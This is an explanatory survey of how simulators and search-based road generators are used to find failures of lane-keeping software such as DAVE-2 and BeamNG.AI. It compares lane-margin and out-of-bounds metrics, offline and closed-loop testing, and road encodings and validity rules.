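# Simulator-based search for the roads on which lane-keeping systems fail

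## Lane-keeping systems and how a simulator tests them

A lane-keeping system is software that steers a car to keep it in its lane. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) places software that only steers at level 1 on the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (full automation). At level 1, the software does one part of the driving and a person does the rest. Cars with more automation also need lane-keeping. When it fails, a car can drift into oncoming traffic or off the road. *Evolutionary Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Müller, 2018) cites crashes, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's Autopilot steered into a concrete lane divider.

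Looking for such failures on real roads is slow and dangerous. According to Müller, a road trial would have to cover hundreds of billions of kilometres before anyone could reliably compare a self-driving car's failure rate with that of human drivers. Researchers therefore let the software drive a simulated car and use a test generator to create the roads. The generator is a program that proposes a road, receives the result of the drive and usually uses it to choose the next road. These generators find failures, but the failures can be hard to interpret. A car leaving its lane on an unrealistic hairpin bend is poor evidence of bad software, and researchers can't rank two generators by their failure counts if the generators count failures by different rules.

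### The task and the two usual test subjects

The task varies little from study to study. The first contest between road generators, described in *SBST Tool Competition 2021* (Panichella, Gambi and colleagues, 2021), used a single flat road across plain grass on a sunny day, with two lanes of fixed width, a solid yellow line between them and white lines at the edges. The car starts at one end and has to reach the other without leaving its lane. Only the shape of the road changes from one test to the next, so rain, glare and worn markings play no part in the failures.

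DAVE-2, a neural network design from NVIDIA, is one of the two pieces of software that usually do the steering in these experiments. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) built it to turn the image from one front camera directly into a steering command, with no separate step for finding lane markings or planning a path. They expressed the command as 1/*r*, where *r* is the turning radius, because *r* becomes infinite on a straight road while 1/*r* passes smoothly through zero between left and right turns. They recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to reduce the mean squared difference between its command and the human's. On a typical drive in New Jersey, their test car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

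Competent drivers rarely stray off course, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of how to get back. Bojarski and colleagues warned that a network that learned only by imitating such recordings would let the car drift slowly off the road. They added images that showed the car shifted or rotated in its lane, and labelled each one with the command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

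Published descriptions of DAVE-2 disagree about its layers. Bojarski and colleagues give it nine: one that normalises the image, five convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image to pick up local patterns, and three fully connected layers, which combine those patterns into one steering value. The network has about 250,000 adjustable parameters. NVIDIA's later paper, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017), has the same numbers. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, and Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues (2023), in *SBFT Tool Competition 2023*, describe three convolutional and five fully connected layers. Both groups cite NVIDIA's design as their source, so it seems likelier that the two numbers were swapped in the write-up than that the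 design was deliberately changed, but anyone who rebuilds the network should check the code.

Each research group trains its own copy of the network inside the simulator rather than testing the one that drove around New Jersey, and the "expert" that the copy imitates is another program. Riccio and Tonella paired camera images with the steering angles of the simulator's autopilot, which computes them geometrically from complete information about the road. Biagiola and colleagues wrote a script that forced the autopilot to keep to the centre of the lane, and discarded every image taken when the car had left the lane. They mention no shifted images like those NVIDIA added. If their network fails to recover from a small error in a bend, the cause may be its training data rather than its design.

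The other test subject is BeamNG.AI, the driver that ships with the BeamNG.tech simulator. It has the geometry of the whole road before the car moves, and it plans a path that keeps the car in its lane and as close as possible to the speed limit. Panichella and colleagues chose it because earlier studies had used it, it needs no training, and testers can change its driving style through settings such as the maximum speed. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* (2022), which presents the test generator Deeper, calls BeamNG.AI an "ML-driven" agent and attributes its lane keeping to a deep neural network. This is hard to reconcile with the contest organisers' account of a planner that optimises a path over a known road. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues, 2021) also describes BeamNG.AI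 as a driver with perfect knowledge of the road that computes an ideal trajectory.

A failure of BeamNG.AI shows that a certain bend at a certain speed defeats a planner with complete information. BeamNG.AI is convenient for comparing road generators, but it uses no camera images, so its failures don't show whether a neural network misreads them. Failures of DAVE-2 are evidence about neural networks, though only about one small network trained on one set of roads. If DAVE-2 fails on a road that BeamNG.AI also cannot drive at the same speed, the failure is weak evidence against DAVE-2, because perhaps no software could have kept the lane there.

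### One test, step by step

A test begins with a list of points on a flat map, 200 by 200 metres in the contests. The test framework draws a smooth curve through the points to get the road's centre line, and takes the first point as the start and the last as the goal. Before anything reaches the simulator, the framework rejects roads that break any of a few rules, for instance by crossing themselves. The simulator then builds the road surface out of polygons and puts the car at the start.

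BeamNG.tech is the research version of a commercial driving game. It models the car as a soft body, a web of many small masses connected by springs, and the behaviour of these parts determines how the whole vehicle behaves. Simulators more commonly treat a car as a few rigid blocks. According to Khatiri and colleagues, soft-body simulation captures vibration, deformation and uneven weight more accurately, but it needs more computing power and works poorly with many vehicles at once. It is a good choice for simulating a single car on a single road.

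When DAVE-2 drives, the simulator renders an image from the on-board camera, the network returns a steering angle, the car moves a little, and the next image depends on the car's new position. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) calls this kind of closed-loop test online testing. Small errors can compound, because once the car has slid off-centre, the network gets an image less like its training data and may steer even worse. When predicted steering angles are compared with recorded ones on fixed images, a prediction does not affect the next image.

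The framework keeps a log during the drive. In freneticlib, a code library for generating test roads, each log entry includes the car's speed, its distance out of bounds, the percentage of the car that is out of bounds and the highest percentage so far. The framework uses the log to determine whether the car failed, then sends the result back to the generator.

Testing roads in a simulator takes time, so generators search selectively instead of trying every road. In the 2023 contest, a generator named CRAG tested an average of 278 roads in three hours with BeamNG.AI driving and 134 with the slower DAVE-2, or roughly 40 and 80 seconds per road.

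### Two ways to define leaving the lane

An out-of-bounds failure occurs when the car leaves its lane by more than a set amount. Researchers measure this amount in two ways, and the choice can change whether a test passes or fails.

Riccio and Tonella measure a lane margin. If *w* is the width of the lane and *d* the distance from the car's centre of mass to the centre of the lane, the margin at any moment is *w*/2 − *d*, and the margin of the drive is the smallest value that occurs:

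margin = min (*w*/2 − *d*)

The margin is *w*/2 if the car never leaves the centre line of its lane, zero if the car's centre reaches the edge of the lane but does not cross it, and negative if it crosses the edge, which counts as a failure.

The contests judge failure by the share of the car outside the lane. The tester sets an out-of-bounds tolerance between 0 and 1, and the framework records a failure when the share exceeds it. At a tolerance of 0.5, more than half the car has to be outside. Panichella and colleagues used 0.95 in one set-up and 0.85 in another, and freneticlib defaults to 0.95.

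Take a lane 4 metres wide and a car 2 metres wide, and suppose for simplicity that the car stays parallel to the lane as it slides outward in a bend. (These numbers are an illustration and come from no experiment.) The log might hold five moments:

| Moment | Distance from lane centre | Margin | Share of car outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the straight | 0.2 m | 1.8 m | 0% |
| Entering the bend | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 0% |
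| Sliding outward | 1.7 m | 0.3 m | 35% |
| Worst point | 2.4 m | −0.4 m | 70% |
| Leaving the bend | 1.1 m | 0.9 m | 5% |

This drive fails by lane margin, which is −0.4 metres, but passes at a tolerance of 0.85 because at most 70% of the car is outside the lane. In a gentler drive where the car never gets more than 1.3 metres from the lane centre, the margin is 0.7 metres, which is a pass. But 15% of the car crosses the line, so the drive fails at a tolerance of 0.1.

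For a car parallel to its lane, the share outside equals 0.5 minus the ratio of the margin to the car's width, so the two measures agree only at a tolerance of 0.5. With the measurements above, a tolerance of 0.85 corresponds to a margin of −0.7 metres and a tolerance of 0.1 to a margin of +0.8 metres.

In 2023, Biagiola and colleagues tested BeamNG.AI at up to 70 km/h with a tolerance of 0.85, and DAVE-2 at up to 25 km/h with a tolerance of 0.1. The generators found fewer failures of DAVE-2 than of BeamNG.AI in the same three hours. Because both the speed and the tolerance differed, this result does not show that DAVE-2 is the better driver.

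The margin helps a search more than the share outside does. In the table, the margin falls from 1.8 to 1.1 metres while the share outside stays at zero. A generator that uses only the share therefore cannot distinguish a car in the middle of its lane from one about to touch the line. The margin gives an early but imperfect warning. Drivers often move towards the outside of the lane before a bend to take it on a wider arc, so a small margin there does not necessarily mean trouble.

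### How a search improves a road

Most generators use a method borrowed from evolution. They keep a population of perhaps a dozen candidate roads and score each one by its fitness, a number that measures how close the road comes to meeting the tester's goal. If the goal is to push the car out of its lane, the lane margin can be used to measure fitness, and roads with smaller margins are fitter.

Mutation makes a small random change to a road, for example by shifting one of the points that define it. Suppose a road with a gentle left-hand bend has a margin of 0.9 metres. The generator moves a point, which tightens the bend, and the simulator returns a margin of 0.4 metres. The changed road is fitter, so it is more likely to stay in the population, and mutating it again may reduce the margin further. Many generators also use crossover, which combines parts of two roads into a new one. Each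 round of change and selection is called a generation.

A search often has two goals at once. Deeper, in the version that entered the 2021 contest, searched for roads that were short and also forced the car far from the lane centre. For example, road A might be 150 metres long with a margin of 0.4 metres, road B 220 metres long with a margin of 0.1, and road C 260 metres long with a margin of 0.3. B is shorter than C and its smaller margin makes it harder, so B dominates C and the search can drop C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is shorter and B is harder. The search keeps both as non-dominated solutions, which are roads that no other road beats on one goal without losing on another.

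### AsFault

Much of this work goes back to AsFault, a road generator introduced in *Automatically Testing Self-Driving Cars with Search-based Procedural Content Generation*, by Gambi, Müller and Fraser (2019). AsFault creates roads using procedural content generation, the video-game technique of building levels by algorithm instead of by hand. A genetic algorithm then refines the roads until the car drives out of its lane.

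Müller's master's thesis of the year before, which Gambi advised, sets out the same approach in more detail. Müller saw a gap in existing research, which either checked a neural network's steering predictions on altered photographs, without any driving, or generated roads at random. He built roads out of segments, joined them into road networks, and made each test a path that the car had to follow through a road network. Mutation replaces a segment, crossover has two forms, join and merge, and the fitness measure depends on the car's distance from its lane. To keep the search manageable, he allowed only flat roads of fixed width with one lane in each direction. In his experiments, evolved tests beat random ones on single roads. Road networks with intersections then revealed more failures and made test generation more efficient.

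Gambi and colleagues tested two self-driving systems with AsFault. AsFault was more efficient than random generation and caused up to twice as many lane departures. Random generation is a weak baseline, but the result showed that feedback from earlier drives is useful.

A failure often depends on how the car arrives at a bend, so a crossover that recombines roads by cutting them in the wrong place can destroy the sequence that caused the failure. *Preliminary Evaluation of Path-aware Crossover Operators for Search-Based Test Data Generation* (2021) proposed crossovers for AsFault that better preserve the link between road segments and the driving behaviour they cause. In early trials on the Simulink driving simulator, these crossovers caused lane departures and also more vision errors than the original operators did.

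AsFault reports how many times the car left the lane and on which segments. The count is the same whether ten departures happen on nearly identical bends or on bends with nothing in common.

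## Prediction error on recorded images versus leaving the lane

Driving one road with DAVE-2 took more than a minute in the 2023 contest, and some simulators are much slower. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, needed up to 20 or 30 minutes per scenario in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. Offline testing avoids these simulations by running the network on a fixed set of recorded images and comparing each predicted steering angle with the angle the driver used. Developers do this routinely after training, and for years most research on testing driving networks used only this method. Of the twelve earlier studies that Ul Haq and colleagues list, eight used offline testing alone, and only three, including AsFault, relied on closed-loop testing.

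If a low offline error meant that a network would keep its lane, there would be little reason to generate roads and simulate them.

### Mean absolute steering error

The usual offline measure is the mean absolute error, or MAE. For *n* images with recorded angles θ₁ … θₙ and predicted angles *p*₁ … *p*ₙ,

MAE = (|θ₁ − *p*₁| + … + |θₙ − *p*ₙ|) / *n*

If the recorded angles are 0°, 2° and 5° and the network predicts 1°, 1° and 5°, the MAE is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67°. Mean squared error, which squares each difference before averaging, gives more weight to large errors. Researchers often rescale the angles so that 1 stands for 25°, so an MAE of 0.1 means an average error of 2.5°.

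Taking absolute values discards the direction of each error, and averaging discards the order in which errors occur. Direction and order both affect where a moving car ends up.

### How small errors add up

In a simplified hypothetical example, a car with 2.5 metres between its axles drives along a straight road at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). If its front wheels are off from straight ahead by an angle δ, its heading turns by roughly (*v*/*L*) × δ every second, where *v* is the speed and *L* the distance between the axles. Here that is four times δ. The car then moves sideways at *v* × sin(heading). A steering error thus accumulates twice, first into heading and then into distance from the lane centre.

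Network A always steers 0.5° too far to the right. Network B is off by 1°, but the direction of its error alternates. It steers too far right for a quarter of a second, then too far left for half a second, then too far right for half a second, and so on.

| Time | A: heading | A: distance from lane centre | B: heading | B: distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1° | 0.04 m | 0° | 0.04 m |
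| 1.5 s | 3° | 0.39 m | 0° | 0.04 m |
| 2.5 s | 5° | 1.09 m | 0° | 0.04 m |
| 3.5 s | 7° | 2.14 m | 0° | 0.04 m |

The rows show B at its farthest from the centre. Its heading swings between 1° left and 1° right, and it never gets more than 4 centimetres from the centre. If the lane is 4 metres wide and the car 2 metres wide, A's side crosses the line after about 2.4 seconds, and its lane margin turns negative after about 3.4 seconds. Yet an offline test ranks A as the better network, because its MAE is 0.5° and B's is 1°. In this model, doubling the speed quadruples the sideways distance A drifts in the same time.

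The example keeps A's error fixed, but a real network might steer back as the car drifted to the right, or it might steer worse. Offline testing doesn't measure how the network responds to the drift.

### What the comparisons found between 2018 and 2023

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained 45 networks to steer through a simulated town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The networks differed in depth, training method and amount of training data, from 0.2 to 80 hours. Each then attempted 25 trips among other cars and pedestrians, in a town and weather absent from its training. For the half of the networks with the lowest error on recorded images, the correlation between mean squared error and the share of trips completed had a strength of 0.39, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Excluding the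 worse half probably lowered this figure.

Two networks had similar prediction errors on recorded images, but one crashed in every trial while the other completed most of them. The network that crashed made a large but brief mistake in a turn, which barely changed its average error.

Codevilla and colleagues also tried to improve the offline measure. Using absolute error raised the correlation to 0.61. To capture the kind of drift in the example above, they added up signed errors over successive images, weighted by speed, but this did no better than absolute error. Adding views from two cameras turned 30 degrees to either side helped more, raising the correlation for mean squared error from 0.39 to 0.77. This suggests that the missing information is how a network steers once the car is off course, which errors on images from a good driver's path barely measure, however they are combined.

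Ul Haq and colleagues looked at individual drives by Autumn, Chauffeur and Komanda, three networks from a public competition run by Udacity, an online education company. All three were trained on real road images. The study generated 90 PreScan scenarios that varied the road, weather, surroundings and traffic. It counted an offline result as acceptable if the MAE was below 2.5°, and a drive as acceptable if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre, which is stricter than requiring the car to stay in the lane.

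| Network | Unacceptable drives, of 90 | Of these, acceptable offline | Acceptable drives, unacceptable offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 76 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 53 | 1 |

The two kinds of test disagreed in 46%, 63% and 60% of scenarios, nearly always because the offline result was too favourable. Offline testing caught 74 of the 224 unacceptable drives. In one scenario the prediction error stayed below 1° on every image, but the car ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

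The table gives only limited support for trusting a bad offline result. Of the 76 scenarios with large errors, 74 (97%) led to unacceptable drives, but 83% of all the drives were unacceptable. The networks drove poorly in PreScan, perhaps partly because they had learned from real images. Chauffeur in particular often had larger errors on simulated images than on matching real ones.

The 2.5° limit is also open to question. Ul Haq and colleagues derived it as the error that would move a car one metre sideways in 2.7 seconds at 30 km/h. The car covers 22.5 metres in that time, so it would drift about a metre if it pointed 2.5° away from the lane. This treats the steering error as a fixed error in heading. If the angle is that of the front wheels, the heading keeps turning, and in the model above an error of about 0.6° is enough to move the car a metre. The dataset gives no unit for its angles,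 so nobody can settle this from the numbers alone. A looser limit than intended would make offline testing miss more failures. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the rank correlation between MAE and distance from the lane centre, which uses no limit, was also below 0.5 for each network.

Offline results would still save time if testers knew under which conditions to trust them. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for such conditions by running more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation. Their best rule for when offline and online tests agree covered Chauffeur on straight roads with a paved surface beside them, and it held in 71% of cases. For Autumn on curved roads, the two kinds of test disagreed 95% of the time. Road generators mostly search curved roads, so Autumn's offline error would be least useful on the roads they produce.

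### The replication

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella disputed this conclusion in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (2023). They repeated the first version of the experiment, which had 50 scenarios and was reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), and objected to two steps in it. First, the correct steering angles came from the simulator's autopilot, which followed a different path from the network, so the two drives produced different images. Second, the MAE covered the whole drive, so a long stretch of good steering could hide a few seconds of very bad steering.

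Their own version used a Donkey Car, a small radio-controlled vehicle, and its simulated twin on the same short track. They retrained Autumn and Chauffeur on images from each and made them fail with 18 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. They computed the error only over the 63 images from the three seconds before the car left the road. To find the correct steering angle for each image, they searched the training data from the same part of the track for the most similar image and used the human driver's angle for that image.

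In the simulator, offline and driving results now agreed in 70 of 72 cases, and offline testing missed 2 of 36 failures. When Stocco and colleagues went back to averaging over whole drives, offline testing missed 20 of the 36. With the physical car, the results agreed in 59 of 72 cases. Most of the 13 disagreements were large prediction errors on laps that went well. The network took a bend differently from the human, for instance by turning in earlier, and this counted as an error although the car was safe.

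Steering errors become large just before a failure, and whole-drive averages hide them. This is useful for diagnosis, but it is much weaker evidence that offline testing can replace driving, because testers can identify the three-second window only after the car has driven and failed. The images in the window also come from that drive, so a tester with only recordings of good driving would not have them. The agreement on safe driving is also based on little data, since the 18 failure-free cases for each trained network all came from one lap.

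The experiments also tested different kinds of failure. Heavy image corruption can make a network's predictions wrong immediately. On a clean road with an awkward bend, prediction errors may stay small while the car drifts, as in Ul Haq and colleagues' example. Road generators try to create this second situation.

### Newer driving models

Recent work has mostly moved to networks that plan a path through traffic several seconds ahead. Their usual offline measure is the L2 error, the distance in metres between the planned positions and those of the recorded driver. *DriveE2E* (2025) compares five such models. VAD had the lowest L2 error, 0.89 metres on average, but UniAD drove best, completing 47% of its simulated test drives successfully. AD-MLP was worst on both measures.

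Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for models tested both offline and in Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. For seven models, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between L2 error and driving score. Recalculating the correlation from the values they list gives about −0.14, but with so few models neither figure differs reliably from zero. UniAD had the lowest L2 error of the seven and the second-worst driving score.

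Wang and colleagues had better results with NAVSIM, a benchmark that also starts from recorded scenes but scores a planned four-second path on whether it hits anything, leaves the drivable area or makes progress. Across eight models, the NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score. Of its components, progress was the best predictor, at 0.83, while staying on the drivable area, the nearest equivalent to keeping the lane, reached 0.71. SafeDrive scored highest on avoiding collisions and on staying on the drivable area, but came fifth of eight in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, which is hard to reconcile with the scoring rules they describe, because those rules count slow driving separately from the driving score.

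Eight models from different research groups can't establish how far the NAVSIM result extends, and none of this work isolates steering on an empty road. The result does agree with the older experiments that distance from a recorded driver's choices is a poor guide to how well different models drive. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, attributes the gap partly to offline tests using situations the expert reached, while closed-loop tests use those the model brings about itself. It adds that offline measures often penalise valid alternatives, as happened with the small physical car.

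### What offline testing is still good for

Offline testing is still a sensible first check because, according to Stocco and colleagues, it can expose training faults, such as a badly chosen learning rate or an unbalanced training set, before anyone connects the network to a simulator. A second survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), recommends treating offline scores as supplementary. They are easy to obtain and reproducible, but they cannot measure how errors accumulate or whether the system recovers from them.

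Offline error can also help to choose between versions of one design. Wang and colleagues cite work at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in which offline error and closed-loop failure rates followed a regular curve as the team increased data and computing power within one family of models. The relation did not hold between families. Even within a family, the choice of error measure matters. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiments, choosing the network with the lowest mean squared error gave the best driver in 6 of 12 comparisons. Choosing the network with the smallest share of images on which the error exceeded a tenth of the correct angle gave the best driver in 10.

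Ul Haq and colleagues point out that offline testing may be enough for software that only warns a human driver, because its predictions don't move the car. For software that steers, recordings still supply real glare, worn markings and traffic, which the simulated roads in this field mostly lack. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* therefore recommends at least one test on real recordings and at least one closed-loop test in which the surroundings react to the car.

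## Describing test roads in numbers and checking that they are valid

A network's errors on recorded images are a poor guide to how it will steer through a bend, so testers have to drive it through simulated bends. A search alters these bends by changing a list of numbers, which a fixed procedure turns into a road. Several kinds of list, or encodings, can describe the same road. Depending on the encoding, a small change to the numbers, called a mutation, may tighten one corner, swing half the road across the map, or produce a road that the test framework rejects before the car has moved.

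### Control points joined by a curve

Riccio and Tonella encode a road as the coordinates of a few control points. They join the points with a Catmull-Rom spline, a chain of cubic curves that passes through the points without sudden changes of direction. Deeper uses the same encoding. According to BeamNG's *Road Spline Types*, the simulator's road editor also fits this type of spline by default.

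Each piece of the curve depends on four points: the two it connects and one neighbour on either side. In its simplest version, the piece from P₂ to P₃ is

position(*t*) = ½ [2P₂ + (P₃ − P₁)*t* + (2P₁ − 5P₂ + 4P₃ − P₄)*t*² + (3P₂ − P₁ − 3P₃ + P₄)*t*³]

as *t* runs from 0 to 1. The outermost points only shape the ends. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) gives an example with nine control points in which the road starts at the second and stops at the eighth.

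Because of this dependence on neighbours, a mutation changes the road only locally. Suppose a straight road has a control point every 20 metres and a mutation moves one of them 5 metres sideways. The road changes only within 40 metres of that point, but its turning radius at the point itself is now 16 metres. A 6-metre shift would reduce the radius to about 13 metres. With points only 10 metres apart, a 5-metre shift would give a radius of 4 metres, which few cars could follow. The encoding doesn't limit how sharp a bend can get, so the search has to discard many of its mutations.

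The curve's sharpness can also jump at a control point, even though its direction changes smoothly. In the example, the radius drops abruptly from about 41 to about 20 metres at the point before the shifted one. Road engineers normally make bends tighten gradually, so a driver rarely has to turn the wheel that suddenly.

Deeper's mutation picks a control point at random and changes its *x* or *y* coordinate, usually by a small amount. If the new road is invalid, it tries another point. Its crossover cuts two lists of control points at the same place and swaps the tails. It makes up to five attempts to get two valid children, and if they all fail, it keeps the parents. *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* reports that crossover had little effect, because the children were either very similar to their parents or invalid, and therefore sets the crossover rate at 0.3 and the mutation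 rate at 0.7. Part of the cause may be that control points are fixed positions on the map, so a tail from another road stays where it was and may join the first part of its new road at a kink.

### Curvature along the road

A road can also be described by a list of curvature values. Curvature is 1/*r*, where *r* is the radius of the turn, and DAVE-2's designers used it to represent steering. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding*, explain this encoding using Frenet frames, which describe a moving object by its direction of travel and by how its path curves and twists. A flat road doesn't twist, so its starting point, starting direction and curvature values determine its whole path.

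Peltomäki and Porres (2024), in *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems*, describe a road with five, seven or nine curvature values between −0.07 and 0.07, each of which applies to the next 15 metres. The road starts near the bottom edge of the map, facing up. The largest value turns it by 0.07 × 15 = 1.05 radians, or about 60 degrees. Because all segments have the same length, a list of curvatures is equivalent to a list of angles between each segment and the one before it.

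Changing one curvature value by 0.01 turns everything after it by about 9 degrees, so a point 60 metres further on moves about 9 metres. The later bends keep their shape and order and rotate together, which is useful when a failure depends on the sequence of bends. The search can also limit the sharpness of a bend directly. But a mutation near the start can push the far end off the map or across an earlier part of the road. At a curvature of 0.07, a full circle takes about 90 metres. A road with five values is 75 metres long, too short to complete one, but a road with nine values is 135 metres long, which is enough.

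Peltomäki and Porres report that random curvature values are much more likely to give a valid road than random points on the map. Roads generated from curvature values are still often invalid. According to Blattner and colleagues, about half the roads from Frenetic, a successful generator that uses this encoding, are valid. *AdaFrenetic at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (2022) describes an extension that adjusts Frenetic's road points to reduce the number of invalid roads.

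Blattner and colleagues' generator, Frenilla, describes each road with 50 curvature values. A mutation picks a position and sets the value there, and the three on either side, to the same random curvature, which inserts a new bend. The paper gives the range as −0.7 to 0.7. A curvature of 0.7 means a radius of 1.4 metres, which no ordinary car can drive, so the range may be a misprint for ±0.07. The roads that scored best were jagged, so the team added a smoothing step and then removed any road whose curvature went beyond ±0.1.

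Blattner and colleagues found no invalid roads among the 1,174 they simulated. This shows that the filter works, but not that the encoding rarely produces invalid roads, because the search had already discarded those. They also say they know of no accepted definition of an overly sharp turn, so they can't rule out that some of their roads are invalid.

### Segment angles and lengths

*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) presents MultiSim, a generator that represents each road by the angles and lengths of its segments. In the paper's example, the vector (−90, −110, 173, −120, −140, 10, 20, 18, 17, 15) represents a road with five segments. The first five numbers are the angles in degrees, and the last five are the lengths. MultiSim converts these numbers into control points and joins the points with a Catmull-Rom spline.

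MultiSim measures each segment's angle from the map's horizontal axis instead of from the previous segment, so a mutation that changes one angle shifts the rest of the road without rotating it. If a 20-metre segment turns by 10 degrees, the rest of the road shifts by about 3.5 metres. If the angles were relative to the previous segment, the rest of the road would rotate too, and a point 100 metres further along would move about 17 metres.

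Measuring each segment's angle from the horizontal makes drastic changes to the whole road less likely, but mutating one angle alters the bends at both ends of that segment. It also makes it harder to see how sharp a bend is. The step from −110 to 173 in the example looks like a turn of 283 degrees, but 173 degrees is the same direction as −187 degrees, so the road turns by 77 degrees. A limit on sharpness has to compare neighbouring angles, allowing for this wrap-around, and account for segment lengths, because the same turn is tighter between short segments.

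### Bézier curves

A Bézier curve also has control points, but it usually passes only through the first and the last, while the others pull it towards them. *Automatic Map Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2022) models the centre lines of lanes as cubic Bézier curves, which have four points:

B(*t*) = (1 − *t*)³P₀ + 3(1 − *t*)²*t*P₁ + 3(1 − *t*)*t*²P₂ + *t*³P₃

The tester supplies a position and a heading for each end of a curve, and the method computes the two middle points by stepping along each heading for half the distance between the ends. Joining several curves makes a longer road, and a join has no kink if both curves have the same heading there.

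Moving control point P₁ by 5 metres moves the curve by at most 2.2 metres, but every point between the two ends moves a little. Klück, Klampfl and Wotawa (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Challenging Road Networks for ALKS Testing*, build a road from one parametric curve and note that changing control points affects the shape of the whole road. Their search still eventually forces the car off its intended path. The drawback comes late in a search, when it has found a bend on which the car almost fails and needs to tighten only that bend.

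Bézier curves make it unnecessary to check separately that the centre line stays on the map. A Bézier curve always stays inside the outline that a rubber band would form around its control points, so if the points are on the map, the centre line is too. A Catmull-Rom curve can leave this outline, as in the earlier example, where the road bulged about 0.4 metres to the opposite side before it reached the shifted point.

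### Learned codes

In the newest approach, a neural network learns its own way to describe roads in numbers. It trains on many example roads and learns to turn short codes into similar roads. The space of all codes is called the latent space, and the search mutates a code instead of a road. *Representation Improvement in Latent Space for Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Humeniuk and Khomh, 2025) develops this idea for self-driving cars and drones.

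A small change to a code usually gives a similar road, but this is not guaranteed, and a single number in the code need not correspond to a recognisable feature, such as the tightness of the second bend. How often the result is invalid depends on the training. WOGAN, Peltomäki and Porres's generator, turns ten random numbers into a list of curvature values. It trains on roads that have already been simulated, all of which passed the validity check, so it has to learn what makes a road valid as well as what makes it hard. A network trained this way will mostly propose roads that resemble its training roads, which raises the share of valid roads but may also keep the search away from unfamiliar ones.

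### How much the encoding matters

*Analysis of Road Representations in Search-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) compares six road representations. The study ran searches with each one on the lane-keeping component in BeamNG.tech, and compared the failures triggered and the diversity of the roads.

Such effects can be large even without any search. Peltomäki and Porres drew samples of 300 random valid roads and grouped those with nearly the same shape. Roads with five curvature values fell into about 50 groups, and roads with nine values into about 110. The nine-value roads, which were longer, were also harder for BeamNG.AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means failure, a quarter of the five-value roads scored 0.65 or lower, and a quarter of the nine-value roads scored 0.47 or lower. Part of this difference must come from length, since a longer road has more places where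 the system can fail.

The driver, the simulator and the random method stayed the same. So if two generators use different encodings, a difference in their failure counts reflects both the quality of the search and the kind of road each encoding tends to produce. A fair test of a search algorithm compares it with random generation in the same encoding, as Peltomäki and Porres did.

### The usual validity rules

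Because every encoding can produce unusable roads, test frameworks check each road before simulating it. The checks resemble one another but aren't identical.

| Work | Start and end | Map | Crossing itself | Sharp turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riccio and Tonella | Must differ | Square of fixed size | Forbidden | No rule listed |
| *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study* | Must differ | Whole road inside | Forbidden | None that force the car into the opposite lane |
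| Peltomäki and Porres | No rule listed | 200 × 200 | Forbidden | None "overly sharp"; own curvature limit 0.07 |
| Blattner and colleagues | No rule listed | 200 × 200 | Forbidden | Curvature at most 0.1 |

Most of these rules are uncontroversial. A road that crosses itself becomes an intersection, where "keep the lane" is ambiguous, and the simulator can't build a road beyond the edge of the map. The sharp-turn rule, however, affects the results. Curvature limits of 0.07 and 0.1 correspond to radii of about 14 and 10 metres, so a 12-metre bend is valid under the 0.1 limit but invalid under the 0.07 limit. Invalid roads don't count as failures, so the stricter limit excludes the bends where a car is most likely to leave its lane.

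The result also depends on where the framework measures the curvature. Peltomäki and Porres's generator produces control points, and the simulator then draws a curve through them, whose curvature may differ from what was intended. For example, if control points lie 60 degrees apart on a circle, the simplest Catmull-Rom curve through them is twice as sharp as the circle at each control point and about a third gentler halfway between them. A road can therefore meet the curvature limit as encoded but exceed it once drawn, so the framework should check the finished road.

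The same problem arises when testers move roads between simulators. *OpenCat* (2025) describes a tool that converts roads from OpenDRIVE, a format widely used in the car industry, into Catmull-Rom splines for the Udacity simulator. Any such conversion fits a new curve, so the tightest bends may differ slightly even if the two curves look the same on a map.

### What road-design guidelines add

The sharpest bend a car can take depends on its speed, but none of the geometric rules accounts for speed. The guidelines of the American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO) give a minimum radius that depends on speed, such as 47 feet at 15 miles per hour.

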